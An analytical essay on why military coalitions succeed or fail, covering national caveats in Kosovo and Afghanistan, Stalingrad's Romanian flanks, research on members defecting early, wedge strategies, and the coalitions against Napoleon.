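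This gives governments a reason to prefer partners that have won before. It is weaker evidence that an unproven partner does harm, because past victories may partly reflect strength that Cranmer and Menninga could not measure.

Battlefield coalitions that included a non-state partner lost most of their battles, but this could be because of the states in them rather than the non-state partners. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer identified 90 such coalitions, and 79 of them contained no democracy. None of the 45 coalitions made up only of democracies had a non-state partner.

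There are also exceptions. In 1975, Cuban troops and the MPLA, an Angolan armed movement, won several battles against larger forces.

### Nineteen governments and one air campaign

Governments can also weaken a coalition by limiting what it may do. On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo Albanians. The alliance expected to need about two days and had approved only about 50 targets, but the campaign lasted 78 days. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traces many of the campaign's problems to the need to keep 19 governments together.

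NATO publicly ruled out a ground invasion. Some parties in one member's coalition government threatened to leave if the alliance used ground troops. Because Yugoslav units did not have to mass against an invasion, they could scatter and hide. NATO also kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet at first, which protected the crews but made targets harder to identify. One senior officer said it was not uncommon to need 15 sorties, or individual flights, to destroy one tank.

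Governments also wanted a say in what the aircraft hit. The commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, but 495 of them (64%) needed higher-level approval, which often took another two weeks. More than 150 targets still lacked approval when the campaign ended. In one case, planners asked to hit several parts of an oil refinery to stop its production. They got permission to hit only some of those parts, so the strikes did not fully disable the refinery.

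Some senior American officials told GAO that these limits made the campaign two to three times as long, which implies that it would have lasted about 26 to 39 days without them. This was a guess by people with a stake in the answer, since senior commanders had wanted to strike central Belgrade from the start. Some of the limits were American. Officials in Washington reviewed targets too, and the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on whether to authorize the air strikes.

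The Kosovo campaign is good evidence that reluctant members can slow a coalition down, but it is less clear that NATO would have done better without them. Some senior US officials doubted that the campaign would have begun if every member had expected it to last almost three months. The alliance stayed united, Yugoslav forces left Kosovo, and no NATO troops died in combat. Cohen and Shelton (2000), then the US defense secretary and the country's top military officer, credited the success to a "cohesive alliance of democratic nations".

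### What troops in Afghanistan could not do

In Kosovo most of the limits applied to the whole alliance. In Afghanistan each government set its own, known as national caveats. Every contingent had an officer who held a "red card" and could tell NATO commanders that the country's troops would not take part in an operation. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, interviewed about 85 officials and officers and rated how tightly 16 governments restricted their forces. NATO generals put the number of known caveats at between 50 and 80. Adding up the troops that each country had in Afghanistan around the end of 2009 gives these totals:

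| Caveats | Countries | Troops |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Romania, Spain, Turkey | 11,695 |
| Medium | Australia, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | 4,500 |
| Medium, later loose | Canada, France | 6,580 |
| Loose | Denmark, Poland, United Kingdom, United States | 57,975 |

Leaving out the Americans, a third of the soldiers served under tight caveats.

Germany largely kept its troops in the north of Afghanistan, which was quieter than the south and east. Until 2009 it also barred them from offensive operations, so they could not fire on enemies who were retreating or changing position. Small German teams trained Afghan battalions and helped them call in artillery and aircraft. When a battalion moved to another part of the country, its German team stayed behind.

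France kept its regular troops in Kabul until 2007. It then let its training teams travel, but only after a call to Paris. Several Canadian officers said that after a large prison break in 2008, a French team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late because they were waiting for permission, and that the delay significantly affected an important operation.

Before 2005, Canadian commanders needed approval from Ottawa for risky missions and sometimes waited 24 hours or more. A few times, the Canadian general in charge of NATO's troops in Kabul had to look for soldiers from other countries instead while officials at home deliberated.

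Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War* lists some unusual restrictions that governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. At least one country did not let its troops deploy at night, and another would not let them work alongside a historical rival. One ally apparently refused to carry Afghans in its helicopters, even wounded ones. Germany would not share photographs from its reconnaissance aircraft if they might help the separate, American-led counterterrorism mission. Some restrictions were unwritten, and commanders discovered them only when a contingent refused to do something.

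In 2006 the governments that had placed caveats on their troops agreed that commanders could use them anywhere in the country in an emergency ("in extremis"). Nobody had defined what counted as an emergency, so commanders could not plan on having those troops.

These accounts show that caveats delayed or prevented particular operations, but not how much caveats affected the war. More than 30 of the people interviewed were Canadian, and by then Canada was among the least restricted contributors and resented the more restricted ones. German officials said that NATO commanders had never asked German troops to come to an ally's aid, but officers from other countries disputed this. Germany also had few armored helicopters, which would have limited its troops under any rules. Governments that were not reluctant to fight imposed caveats too. The scholar Sten Rynning told PolitiFact that the US Marines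 arrived in Helmand with several caveats, which affected the British and the overall commander.

### Why governments impose caveats

Germany had the third-largest contingent in the force and a capable army, so military weakness does not explain its caveats. Saideman and Auerswald attribute most of the differences between countries to how their governments make decisions. Where several parties share power, the less enthusiastic ones demand conditions before they agree to send troops. Eight countries had such governments for at least part of the war, and all of them except Denmark imposed significant caveats. The conditions also tend to last, because changing them means renegotiating the agreement between the parties.

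Limits on troops can change quickly when one person sets them. Canada's became much looser in 2005, when General Rick Hillier took over its armed forces after years of frustration with restrictions in the Balkans and Afghanistan. France moved troops into more dangerous areas after Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007.

Public opinion explains less. On average, 35% of Britons and 38% of Germans supported the mission, yet Britain's caveats were loose and Germany's were tight. But the comparison covers only 16 countries, and Romania and Spain had tight caveats without a coalition government.

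Enemy pressure can also lead governments to loosen caveats. In 2009 American reinforcements in the south pushed insurgents north into the German sector, where violence rose sharply. Germany's defense minister lifted some of the limits on offensive operations, apparently without telling the parliament's defense committee.

### Bases and airspace in the war on Iran

Governments can also limit what a partner does from their territory. Spain refused to let the United States use bases in Spain for the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. In late March, it confirmed it had closed its airspace to aircraft involved in the war. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said Spain had rejected all flight plans connected with the war, including those of refueling aircraft, according to The Aviationist (2026).

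Spain's refusal to let US planes involved in the Iran war use its airspace forced bombers to change their routes and logistics (Channels TV, *Spain Shuts Airspace For US Planes Involved In Iran War*, 2026). Army Recognition, a trade publication, estimated that routes became 25% to 35% longer and that planners needed 30% to 50% more tanker aircraft. Italy refused to let American aircraft stop in Sicily because the request came after takeoff, which left no time for the necessary vote in parliament (Kington, *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*, 2026).

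Spain and Italy were American allies but not members of the wartime coalition, so their refusals were not limits on their own troops. The refusals made missions more expensive, but the United States could still fly bombers from Britain.

Hosting a partner's aircraft can also make a country a target, so the bases that partners provided to the Americans added to the number of places to defend. In October 2026 the American bombers left the British base at Fairford amid security fears (Watkins, *All US bombers depart RAF Fairford amid security fears*, 2026). The next month the United States moved aircraft from another British base to Germany and Spain, reportedly because of an Iranian threat (CBS News, *U.S. military moves aircraft from RAF Mildenhall base in U.K*, 2026).

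### When a junior partner is worth having

A state leading a coalition has to decide which partners are worth the trouble. Schmitt's *Allies That Count* compares 12 junior partners in the 1991 Gulf War, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and also analyzes 204 junior partners since the end of the Cold War. The larger analysis codes each partner yes or no on several traits to find which combinations go with being useful.

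In Schmitt's formula, a partner is useful if it has high international standing, or if its forces are both of good quality and well integrated with those of the leading state. A partner with high standing can be useful even if its army contributes little, because its presence makes the war look more legitimate. *One For All and All For One*, Concordiam's review of Schmitt's book, notes that junior partners may also lead neighboring countries to join.

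The formula covers political as well as military usefulness, so a partner can count as useful without improving the odds of victory. Schmitt's chapter on Iraq, for example, is subtitled "utility in defeat". The results also depend on Schmitt's judgment of each partner's usefulness, which is harder to code than whether a side won.

Saideman and Auerswald suggest that a partner's influence depends on the size of its contingent multiplied by its flexibility. Canada had fewer troops in Afghanistan than Germany (2,830 versus 4,280) but seems to have had more influence because its troops fought where NATO needed them.

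### The Romanian armies at Stalingrad

Political scientists have studied caveats and junior partners mostly in wars where the enemy could not break a NATO army's line. In the autumn of 1942, the Soviet Union could break the lines of Germany's allies. As Germany sent more of its own units into Stalingrad, it left its long flanks there to Romanian, Italian and Hungarian armies, according to Warfare History Network. In early October the Romanian Third Army took over a stretch of the front northwest of the city, facing bridgeheads that Soviet troops already held across the Don. Another Romanian army guarded the southern flank. Both Romanian armies were short of heavy weapons, including guns that could stop Soviet tanks.

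According to Beevor, in *Stalingrad (Operation Uranus)*, Soviet planners already suspected that they should attack the Romanians on both sides of the German Sixth Army, and reconnaissance and prisoner interrogations confirmed it. The attack began on November 19, and within four days the two Soviet thrusts met behind the city, trapping more than 200,000 Axis soldiers, most of them German. The last of them surrendered in early February.

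Soviet commanders then attacked the Italian army on the Don in December and the Hungarian one in January, with similar success. In late November they had attacked German troops around Rzhev, west of Moscow, and failed with heavy losses. The contrast supports the idea that the other attacks succeeded because Germany's allies were weak, but the Germans at Rzhev also had strong fortifications and more mobile reserves.

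Germany would not clearly have done better without the Romanians. It put them on the flanks because it had too few troops of its own, and without them it would have had to hold the same line more thinly or retreat to a shorter one. German choices also made the Romanian sectors weaker than they had to be. The commander of the Romanian Third Army wanted to eliminate the Soviet bridgeheads before the attack, but the German command did not give him the means.

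Single states have weak sectors too. In May 1940 German tanks crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, where poorly trained reservists held part of the French line. A coalition's weak sectors may be easier to find, because an enemy that knows which country holds a stretch of front can often guess how well armed its defenders are.

Stalingrad shows that an enemy can use one member's weakness to destroy another member's army, but one case can't show how often this happens, and historians remember this one because the attack worked. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to record which country held each stretch of front in many wars, including the weak sectors that no enemy attacked.

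## How often members leave a war early, and why

After Stalingrad, Germany's partners began looking for ways to leave the war. Italy signed an armistice with the Allies in September 1943, and Romania, Finland and Bulgaria abandoned Germany in August and September 1944. Germany had to replace their troops with its own, and some of its former partners then fought against it.

A coalition member defects when it stops fighting while its partners want it to continue. Coalitions can break up this way because each member has a government that can make its own peace, which a province or army corps of a single state can rarely do.

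### How many members leave

The best evidence on exits from wars between states comes from Weisiger's *Exiting the Coalition* (2016). The figures here are from a 2015 draft, which covers 208 coalition members in wars from 1816 to 2003. Of these, 41 (20%) left before their war ended, and 32 (15%) did so voluntarily.

A government that surrenders after the enemy has overrun its country has not really abandoned its partners. Some cases are hard to classify. France signed an armistice in June 1940 with much of its territory occupied, but some of its ministers had wanted to fight on from North Africa, and three months earlier it had promised Britain not to make a separate peace.

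Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, found 19 defections among 143 troop contributions (13%) to 43 coalition operations. The operations were military interventions, many of them in other countries' civil wars, and the sample excluded the leading states and the smallest contingents. A state defected if it withdrew its troops or changed their mission before the leading state did, and historical sources showed that the two had disagreed. The Soviet Union's partners in the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia therefore do not count as defectors, because Moscow told them to go home.

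Allies break promises to join a war more often than partners leave one early. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that states violated about one-third of the alliances that wars triggered over the past two centuries. An older estimate of the violation rate, cited by Long in *A Winning Proposition?*, was 25%.

| Commitment | Cases | Share broken |
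|---|---|---|
| Coalition member stays in an interstate war, 1816–2003 | 208 | 20%, or 15% if only voluntary exits count |
| Partner stays in an intervention led by another state, 1946–2001 | 143 | 13% |
| Ally keeps a treaty promise when war comes, past two centuries | – | About 33% |

A government that sends troops has already shown some commitment, so it should be more reliable than one that has only signed a treaty. The alliance figure may also be too pessimistic. Long describes an argument that attackers prefer targets whose allies look unreliable, and that the alliances tested in war are therefore less reliable than average.

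### Members who fight apart

Weisiger argues that members fighting separately from their partners are attractive targets for an enemy that wants to split the coalition. A member with its own front can agree to a ceasefire there, which lets the enemy move its troops elsewhere. A member whose divisions stand between those of its partners would have to pull them out through the partners' lines, and the partners would probably notice before a deal was complete.

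Weisiger collected figures on how many troops each coalition member had on each front as the war went on, to see whether it was fighting beside its partners or alone. About 30% of members fighting alone left the war within a year, compared with 4% of those on a common front.

Weisiger's draft is inconsistent about how much fighting apart raises the rate of exit. The text puts the increase at about fourfold, but the regression coefficient implies about eightfold. In a hazard model, a coefficient *b* multiplies the hazard by e^*b*, so a fourfold increase requires a coefficient of about 1.4 and an eightfold one about 2.1. The percentages fit the larger figure better. If 4% of members on a common front leave in a year, about 15% would leave at four times the hazard and about 28% at eight times. In the published article, Weisiger still concludes that countries fighting alone are more likely to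 leave.

Fighting on separate fronts may not cause the whole gap in how often states leave early, because states that share a front differ from those that don't. Small contingents usually serve on the leading state's front, as most of the United Nations members did in Korea, and a government that has sent one battalion saves little by bringing it home. A state with its own front often has the enemy on its border, suffers heavy losses and wants territory that its partners care little about. Such a state might be just as likely to leave if its army moved to a shared front.

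### Members of losing coalitions

Weisiger also finds that members are more likely to leave when the coalition has done worse in recent fighting, measured using battle deaths over the course of the war. If a coalition killed two enemy soldiers for each one it lost in the first year but now loses one for each it kills, its prospects have worsened, even though it is still ahead in the war as a whole. Capability scores from the year before a war cannot show this change.

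Battle deaths are an imperfect guide to who is winning. In the spring of 1918 the German army advanced farther in France than it had in years, but it lost soldiers it could not replace. Governments also judge their prospects by food supplies, unrest at home and the arrival of new enemies.

Weisiger's result bears on an old disagreement about how coalitions respond to danger. Some scholars expect danger to unite members, because they need one another most when the enemy is strong. Others expect it to divide them, because each stands to gain less from fighting on and more from making peace first. A free-riding theory would predict that members who contribute little leave first, especially when their partners can win without them.

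Members leave more often after setbacks, which fits the view that danger divides coalitions better than it fits the other views. This need not conflict with Moller's finding that battlefield coalitions integrate their commands when their losses mount, because both can happen in the same war. In the winter of 1917 to 1918, Russia left the Allied coalition while Britain and France moved toward a single commander. Britain and France had less reason than Russia to expect tolerable terms from Germany, and neither could easily defend itself if the other stopped fighting.

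Little evidence supports the idea that free riders leave first. Pilster and colleagues found that the number of coalition members had no clear effect on withdrawal, although members of larger coalitions should have more chance to leave the work to others. States with larger contingents were, if anything, more likely to withdraw, but this result was significant only at the 10% level in one model and not significant in another. The data also left out the smallest contingents, which may have hidden some free riders.

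Members do sometimes leave a coalition that is winning, as France did in 1859.

### Why exits come in groups

If each of ten coalition members has a 4% chance of leaving in a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stay is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. If the ten fight on separate fronts and each has a 30% chance of leaving, the chance that all ten stay is 0.70¹⁰, or about 3%.

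But the decisions are not independent. In Weisiger's draft, the recent exit of a partner raises the risk that another member will leave almost tenfold at first, judging by the coefficient, and the effect then fades. The annual rates could stay the same while the exits happened together. In the extreme case, the members would all leave or all stay:

| | Common front | Fighting apart |
|---|---|---|
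| Chance that a given member leaves within a year | 4% | 30% |
| Average number of exits among ten members | 0.4 | 3 |
| Chance that all ten stay if exits are independent | 66% | 3% |
| Chance that all ten stay if they all act together | 96% | 70% |

The true chance that all ten stay lies between the values in the last two rows. Clustering therefore makes a coalition more likely to survive the year intact, but also more likely to collapse.

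A shared cause can make exits cluster even if no member reacts to another's exit. Suppose ten members fight separately, half of such wars go well and half go badly, and each member's chance of leaving within a year is 10% in the good wars and 50% in the bad ones. The average chance of leaving is still 30%. But compared with a 30% chance in every war, the chance that all ten stay rises from 3% to about 17%, and the chance that at least five leave rises from 15% to about 31%.

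One exit can also directly cause others, by weakening the partners who remain or by making each of them afraid of being the last to negotiate. Suppose a member leaves and the tenfold increase in risk lasts for one month. The chance that at least one of the nine remaining members leaves during that month rises from 3% to 26% if they are fighting on a common front, and from 23% to 93% if they are fighting apart. These figures are somewhat too high, because the annual rates behind them already include members who left after a partner did. Even so, the increase is large enough that an enemy would give up a lot to bring about the first defection.

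The coalition led by Germany in the First World War broke up in about six weeks. Bulgaria signed an armistice on September 29, 1918, the Ottoman Empire on October 30, Austria-Hungary on November 3 and Germany on November 11. Bulgaria's exit cut the land route between Germany and the Ottoman Empire and opened the way for the Allied army in Greece to move toward Austria-Hungary. But all four states were already losing, so they might have given up at about the same time anyway. Measuring recent losses, as Weisiger does, helps to separate the effect of an ally's exit from the effect of losing, but it cannot capture factors such as hunger and exhaustion.

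A strong partner can sometimes stop a chain of departures by force. When Hungary's leader, Miklós Horthy, announced an armistice with the Soviet Union in October 1944, the Germans removed him and installed a government that kept fighting.

### How enemies split coalitions

An enemy can try to cause the first exit by making offers or threats to one member. Political scientists call this a wedge strategy, and Napoleon's separate peace treaties are well-known examples. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) examines a version called selective accommodation, in which a state makes concessions to a lesser rival to isolate its main one. In 1939 Germany offered the Soviet Union a share of eastern Europe, which kept it out of a coalition with Britain and France. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s but failed.

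Crawford (2021) argues in *The Power to Divide* that wedge strategies, which aim to separate an enemy from its allies or likely allies, work best when a state makes credible concessions to those allies, and that the state's own alliances can get in the way. In the First World War, Germany wanted to keep Italy out by offering it territory, but the land belonged to Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, which was slow to give it up. Britain, France and Russia could easily promise Austrian land, and Italy joined them in May 1915. Compared with a single state, a coalition is therefore easier to split, and its members may block offers that could split the other side.

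Russia's exit from the First World War shows how several causes can work together. In September 1914 Russia, Britain and France agreed that none of them would make a separate peace. But Russia's army fought on the Eastern Front, far from its allies' armies, and by 1917 it had suffered enormous losses. The tsar abdicated in March, but the new government kept Russia in the war. In April Germany let Vladimir Lenin, whose Bolshevik party opposed the war, travel home through German territory from exile in Switzerland. A Russian offensive failed in July. The Bolsheviks took power in November and agreed to an armistice in December.

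Germany demanded huge areas of land at the peace talks in Brest-Litovsk. When the Bolsheviks refused to sign, German troops resumed their advance, and Russia accepted harsher terms in March 1918. Romania, which had depended on Russian help, agreed to an armistice in December 1917 and signed a peace treaty in May 1918.

The sequence fits Weisiger's findings, since Russia was fighting on a separate front and left after defeats, and a neighboring member then left too. But Russia also had a revolution, and its new government felt no duty to keep the tsar's promises, so we cannot tell how much the separate front mattered.

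Germany drove this wedge mostly by force, rather than with the generosity Crawford recommends. It moved dozens of divisions to France in time for its spring offensive, but its harsh terms forced it to leave hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the east to control the land it had taken.

### When members start to negotiate

In the Crimean War, France changed the outcome by threatening to leave, without doing so. Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Piedmont took the Russian port of Sevastopol in September 1855. By then, France had supplied the largest Allied army and lost several times as many men as Britain, mostly to disease. Napoleon III wanted to end the war, while the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wanted to attack Russia again in 1856. Russian and French go-betweens were already in contact.

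In December 1855 Austria, which had stayed out of the Crimean War, sent Russia peace terms that it had worked out with France. Napoleon III made clear he would not fight another year for British aims alone. Russia accepted the terms in January 1856, and Britain agreed to make peace because it could not easily carry on by itself. All the Allies signed the same treaty, so the war would not appear on a list of early exits, even though France's readiness to leave largely decided when it ended.

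*Speaking with one voice* (Min, 2022) studies when coalition members negotiate, using the Allies in the Crimean War as its main case. Min also analyzed two centuries of interstate wars, combining battle records with daily data on negotiations. Members' willingness to negotiate depended on how the fighting was going and how evenly they shared the military burden. Min compares them to hunters surrounding a stag, who will probably continue while the hunt is going well but may turn to rabbits if the stag keeps injuring them.

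Min measures how uneven contributions are on a scale from 1/*n*, when all *n* members contribute equally, to 1, when a single member contributes everything. Half of all coalitions score above 0.66, so most are quite lopsided. The Crimean coalition was more balanced. When one state supplies most of the army, the others can hardly continue without its consent. In a more balanced coalition, several governments have to agree to keep fighting, and any of them can cause a crisis by opening talks.

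Min's results change little when recent fighting is measured over 30 or 90 days, or when the Korean War is left out. Leaving out Korea is a useful check because the United States had full operational control of the United Nations forces there, which made that coalition unusual.

Governments sometimes open talks without wanting peace. Min reports in *Words of War* that two-thirds of interstate wars over the past two centuries ended with a negotiated agreement, but distinguishes sincere negotiations from insincere ones, which states can use to help them fight. In a coalition, a member that learns of a partner's secret talks cannot easily tell whether the partner is buying time or preparing to leave, and may start its own talks as a precaution.

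### Democracies and new leaders

In *Fighting to the Finish* (2012), Choi applied the argument about veto players to wartime coalitions and found that democracies were more likely than other states to stay until the end of the war.

*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) reaches the opposite conclusion about promises to join a war. It argues that democratic policy is unstable because majorities shift and small interest groups can have a lot of influence. Democracies therefore gain the most from putting their promises in writing, which could explain why their alliances last a long time even though democracies are less likely to come to an ally's aid. Both findings could be right, since the politics that makes it hard for a democracy to leave a war could also make it hard to enter one.

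Pilster and colleagues studied what happens when a country gets a new leader while its troops are abroad. They give three reasons a new leader might bring the troops home. New leaders may hold different views about the use of force. They may also judge bad news more honestly, because they did not make the original decision and need not justify it. And they have made fewer promises to the supporters and foreign allies who wanted the operation.

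A change of leader occurred during 33 of the 143 troop contributions. The risk of defection was about 10 percentage points higher on average when the leader changed, a large increase given the overall rate of 13%. This may partly be because leaders often lose office when a war is unpopular or going badly, and those conditions also encourage withdrawal. Pilster and colleagues therefore also compared cases that were similar except for the change of leader, and again found support for their argument.

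Partners were also more likely to leave operations that were in another country's internal conflict or were meant to be neutral. Partners farther from the fighting were more likely to leave. Those closest to the leading state were too, perhaps because neighbors compete for influence. Uganda and Rwanda invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo together in 1998, supported different factions of the same rebel group, and were fighting each other a year later.

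Their fullest model may help explain why scholars disagree about democracies. Being a democracy lowers a partner's score for defection by 5.0, a large effect. When both hold a national election during the operation, however, a democracy's score rises by 4.8 more than an autocracy's, which nearly cancels that advantage. Democracies would then be very reliable between elections but no better than autocracies around them. But the model has 14 variables and only 19 defections, so its estimates could change a lot with a few more cases.

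### Leaving Iraq and Afghanistan

The coalition that occupied Iraq after the 2003 invasion included troops from 29 democracies. These countries had 51 leaders between them during the following years, and 18 of those leaders announced an early withdrawal.

Several of the leaders who withdrew troops from Iraq had taken office after their countries joined the war. José Zapatero won Spain's election in March 2004, three days after train bombings in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Within two months he brought home the 1,300 Spanish soldiers in Iraq, as he had promised before the bombings. Romano Prodi in Italy and Kevin Rudd in Australia also ended or reduced their countries' roles after defeating governments that had supported the war.

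Other new leaders kept their troops in Iraq. Poland's stayed through several changes of government, and Britain's stayed when Gordon Brown replaced Tony Blair. Some leaders who withdrew, including Junichiro Koizumi in Japan and Anders Fogh Rasmussen in Denmark, had sent the troops themselves. The leader's party and the cost of the war therefore seem to have mattered as well as the change of leader.

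Only two of the 18 leaders who announced an early withdrawal did so in the two months before a national election. Most did so well before the next vote, perhaps so that voters would have moved on to other issues. However, according to Pilster and colleagues, an earlier study by Tago found that countries were more likely to end their role in Iraq in election months, and that a change of leader made no clear difference.

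Insurgents could use wedge strategies too. In July 2004 kidnappers threatened to kill a Filipino truck driver unless the Philippines withdrew from Iraq. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo brought the country's contingent of about 50 soldiers home a month early, over American objections, and the kidnappers released the driver. The withdrawal barely weakened the coalition militarily, but other groups could see that taking hostages had worked.

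François Hollande defeated Nicolas Sarkozy in France's presidential election in May 2012 and withdrew French combat troops from Afghanistan by November, about two years ahead of the planned handover to the Afghan government. The Dutch governing coalition broke up in February 2010 over whether to extend the country's mission in Afghanistan, and Dutch troops left their main province there that summer.

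Governments that want to leave often look for a compromise. In *How and Why States Defect from Contemporary Military Coalitions*, McInnis draws on experience managing the Afghanistan coalition for the Pentagon and concludes that governments defect when they see growing political and military risks, but that pressure from allies largely determines whether they withdraw completely or find a less dangerous role. Canada ended its combat mission in Kandahar in 2011 and sent about 950 soldiers to train Afghan forces, mostly around Kabul. It was still a member of the coalition, but the coalition had lost one of the few contingents that could fight in the south.

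## Coalitions against one strong, united opponent

Canada and its partners could leave Afghanistan without fearing that the Taliban would invade them. A government at war with a stronger neighbor risks invasion if it stops fighting, and it can't expect to win alone. Most coalition wars instead involve several states fighting one weaker state, as in the 1991 Gulf War, or two coalitions fighting each other, as in the world wars. The regressions by Morey and by Graham and colleagues pool all these wars, so they give no separate win rate for coalitions against one state that is stronger than any single member. The evidence on those coalitions comes from a handful of wars.

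### Seven coalitions against France

The longest series of such wars lasted from 1792 to 1815, when other European states fought revolutionary and then Napoleonic France. Historians often count seven coalitions, but Schneid (2011), in *The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, counts six and lists the campaign of 1815 separately.

| Coalition | Main members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, the Netherlands, Piedmont-Sardinia | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
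| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew in 1799, Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden, Naples | Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians within three months |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia, Sweden | Prussia collapsed in 1806 and Russia made peace in 1807 |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Austria made peace after a defeat at Wagram |
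| Sixth, 1813–14 | Britain, Russia, Prussia, Sweden, and Austria from August 1813 | Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | Napoleon abdicated again after Waterloo |

France did not always fight alone. From 1805 several German princes fought on its side, and in 1812 even Austria and Prussia sent troops to help it invade Russia. But Napoleon directed all these forces, so his side had the unity that his enemies lacked.

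The early coalitions had a smaller advantage in numbers than the total size of their armies would imply. At full wartime strength, the Austrian and Prussian armies had 497,000 and 195,000 men, together about three times the roughly 220,000 France had when the war began. But neither power sent its whole army west, and by the end of 1793 France had expanded its army to 750,000.

In Schneid's account, the allies cooperated badly because each power settled on its own war aims before any of them had a realistic chance of beating France. Prussia, for example, worried about Russia's expansion in Poland. France wanted fewer enemies, so it made peace with Prussia and Spain in 1795. It then moved troops from the quiet fronts to the Rhine and Italy, and Napoleon's victories in Italy forced Austria to accept terms in 1797.

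In 1805 Napoleon beat his enemies one at a time without needing a separate peace. He marched from the Channel coast into Germany and trapped an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians could reach it, then beat the Russians and the remaining Austrians at Austerlitz. Prussia stayed neutral that year, and when it went to war the next year, Napoleon destroyed its main armies while the Russians were still too far away to help. In 1809 Austria fought without Prussia, and Russia, by then allied to France, sent an army into Austrian Poland.

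The great powers Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia all opposed France at various times, but no coalition before 1813 included all four.

### Why states stayed out or left

The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996 that European states mostly failed to resist Napoleon because he offered rewards to those that stayed out and credibly threatened those that didn't. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that the states fought first and made peace only after losing. Of the ten departures from British-led coalitions that Whiteneck lists, seven followed military losses or occupation and one followed a threat of invasion. Whiteneck attributes the other two to a quarrel over Poland and to a Russian tsar hostile to Britain.

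Some of these entries are wrong. Prussia made peace in 1795, not 1793, and it could not have left the Second Coalition because it never joined. The corrected record still mostly supports Whiteneck, and it fits Weisiger's finding that members tend to leave after setbacks.

Whiteneck models the decision to join a coalition against France as a simple game between France and one continental state, which ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). France does better by threatening the state than by offering it rewards, whatever the state does, so only the outcomes under a threat matter. If Britain is not actively fighting, the state ranks staying out at 2 and joining at 1, so it stays out. If Britain supplies money, ships and troops, staying out falls to 1 and joining rises to 4, so the state joins.

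The game fits Austria's behavior, since Austria took British money and went to war in both 1805 and 1809. It doesn't explain why Prussia stayed out both times, or why Austria lost. Britain's subsidies to its allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812, but France still won every continental war in those two decades except its invasion of Russia in 1812 and the unfinished war in Spain.

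### What France lost in Russia

Napoleon took about 600,000 men into Russia in 1812. According to *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*, a history of the 1813 campaign, 93,000 came back, and more than half of them were Austrians and Prussians, whose governments soon changed sides. He also lost 180,000 horses.

Prussia joined Russia in February 1813. It promised to field 80,000 men and Russia 150,000, and both promised not to make a separate peace. By the end of April Napoleon had rebuilt his army in Germany to almost 200,000 men, and in May he beat the new allies twice, at Lützen and Bautzen.

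The allies were poorly commanded. At Bautzen, Tsar Alexander ignored the objections of the commander-in-chief, Ludwig Adolph zu Wittgenstein, and sent the few reserves to the wrong wing. Wittgenstein took a nap under a tree. Afterward, the next commander, Michael Barclay de Tolly, wanted to withdraw into Poland for six weeks and leave the Prussians to follow him or face Napoleon alone, but Alexander overruled him. Sked's *Wars of Liberation* also describes the Russians as ready to abandon their allies at this point.

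Lützen and Bautzen come closest to showing the effect of the Russian disaster alone, because Austria had not yet joined and the allies had not yet reorganized. Napoleon still won both battles, though he had more men each time. But he had too little cavalry to pursue the beaten armies, and at Lützen he lost about 22,000 men to the allies' 11,400. With 90,000 soldiers sick, he agreed to an armistice in June. His losses in Russia probably saved the coalition from destruction that spring, but they did not enable it to beat him.

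### The Trachenberg plan

Austria entered the war against France after the armistice ended on August 17. Turner (2003), in *The Complexity of Coalition Operations*, calls this the major turning point of the campaign. The Austrian general Karl Philipp zu Schwarzenberg took command of all the allied forces. The allies formed three main armies, of 220,000, 140,000 and 105,000 men, each with troops from at least two countries. They mixed the troops partly so that Napoleon could not destroy one country's army at a time, and partly so that no government could easily act for itself. Weisiger's findings on shared fronts suggest that this should also have made it harder for any member to leave.

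During the armistice, at Trachenberg in Silesia, the allies agreed on how to use these armies. *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* calls the final version the Reichenbach Plan. Since Napoleon could be in only one place at a time, the army he marched against would retreat and draw him after it, while the other two attacked his flanks and supply lines and fought his marshals. According to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, the original terms were less cautious and had the allied armies advancing toward his main force.

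The first three weeks of fighting went as follows:

| Battle | French commander | French side's losses | Coalition losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Großbeeren, August 23 | Oudinot | Over 3,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Katzbach, August 26 | Macdonald | 30,000 by September 1, including the retreat | Under 1,000 on the day |
| Dresden, August 26–27 | Napoleon | 10,000 | 38,000 |
| Kulm, August 29–30 | Vandamme | 25,000 | 11,000 |
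| Dennewitz, September 6 | Ney | 21,500 | 9,700 |

The allies won all four battles against Napoleon's subordinates. At Dresden, Schwarzenberg attacked before Napoleon arrived, stayed to fight him, and lost badly with 215,000 men against 135,000. This is good evidence for the plan, because the same coalition, with the same advantage in numbers, lost when it fought the kind of battle it had planned to avoid. But Napoleon's marshals were weaker generals than he was, so the allies might have beaten them under other plans.

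In less than a month France and its allies lost 150,000 men, and another 50,000 fell sick. In October the coalition armies converged on Leipzig, where they greatly outnumbered Napoleon and beat him. His German allies changed sides or went home.

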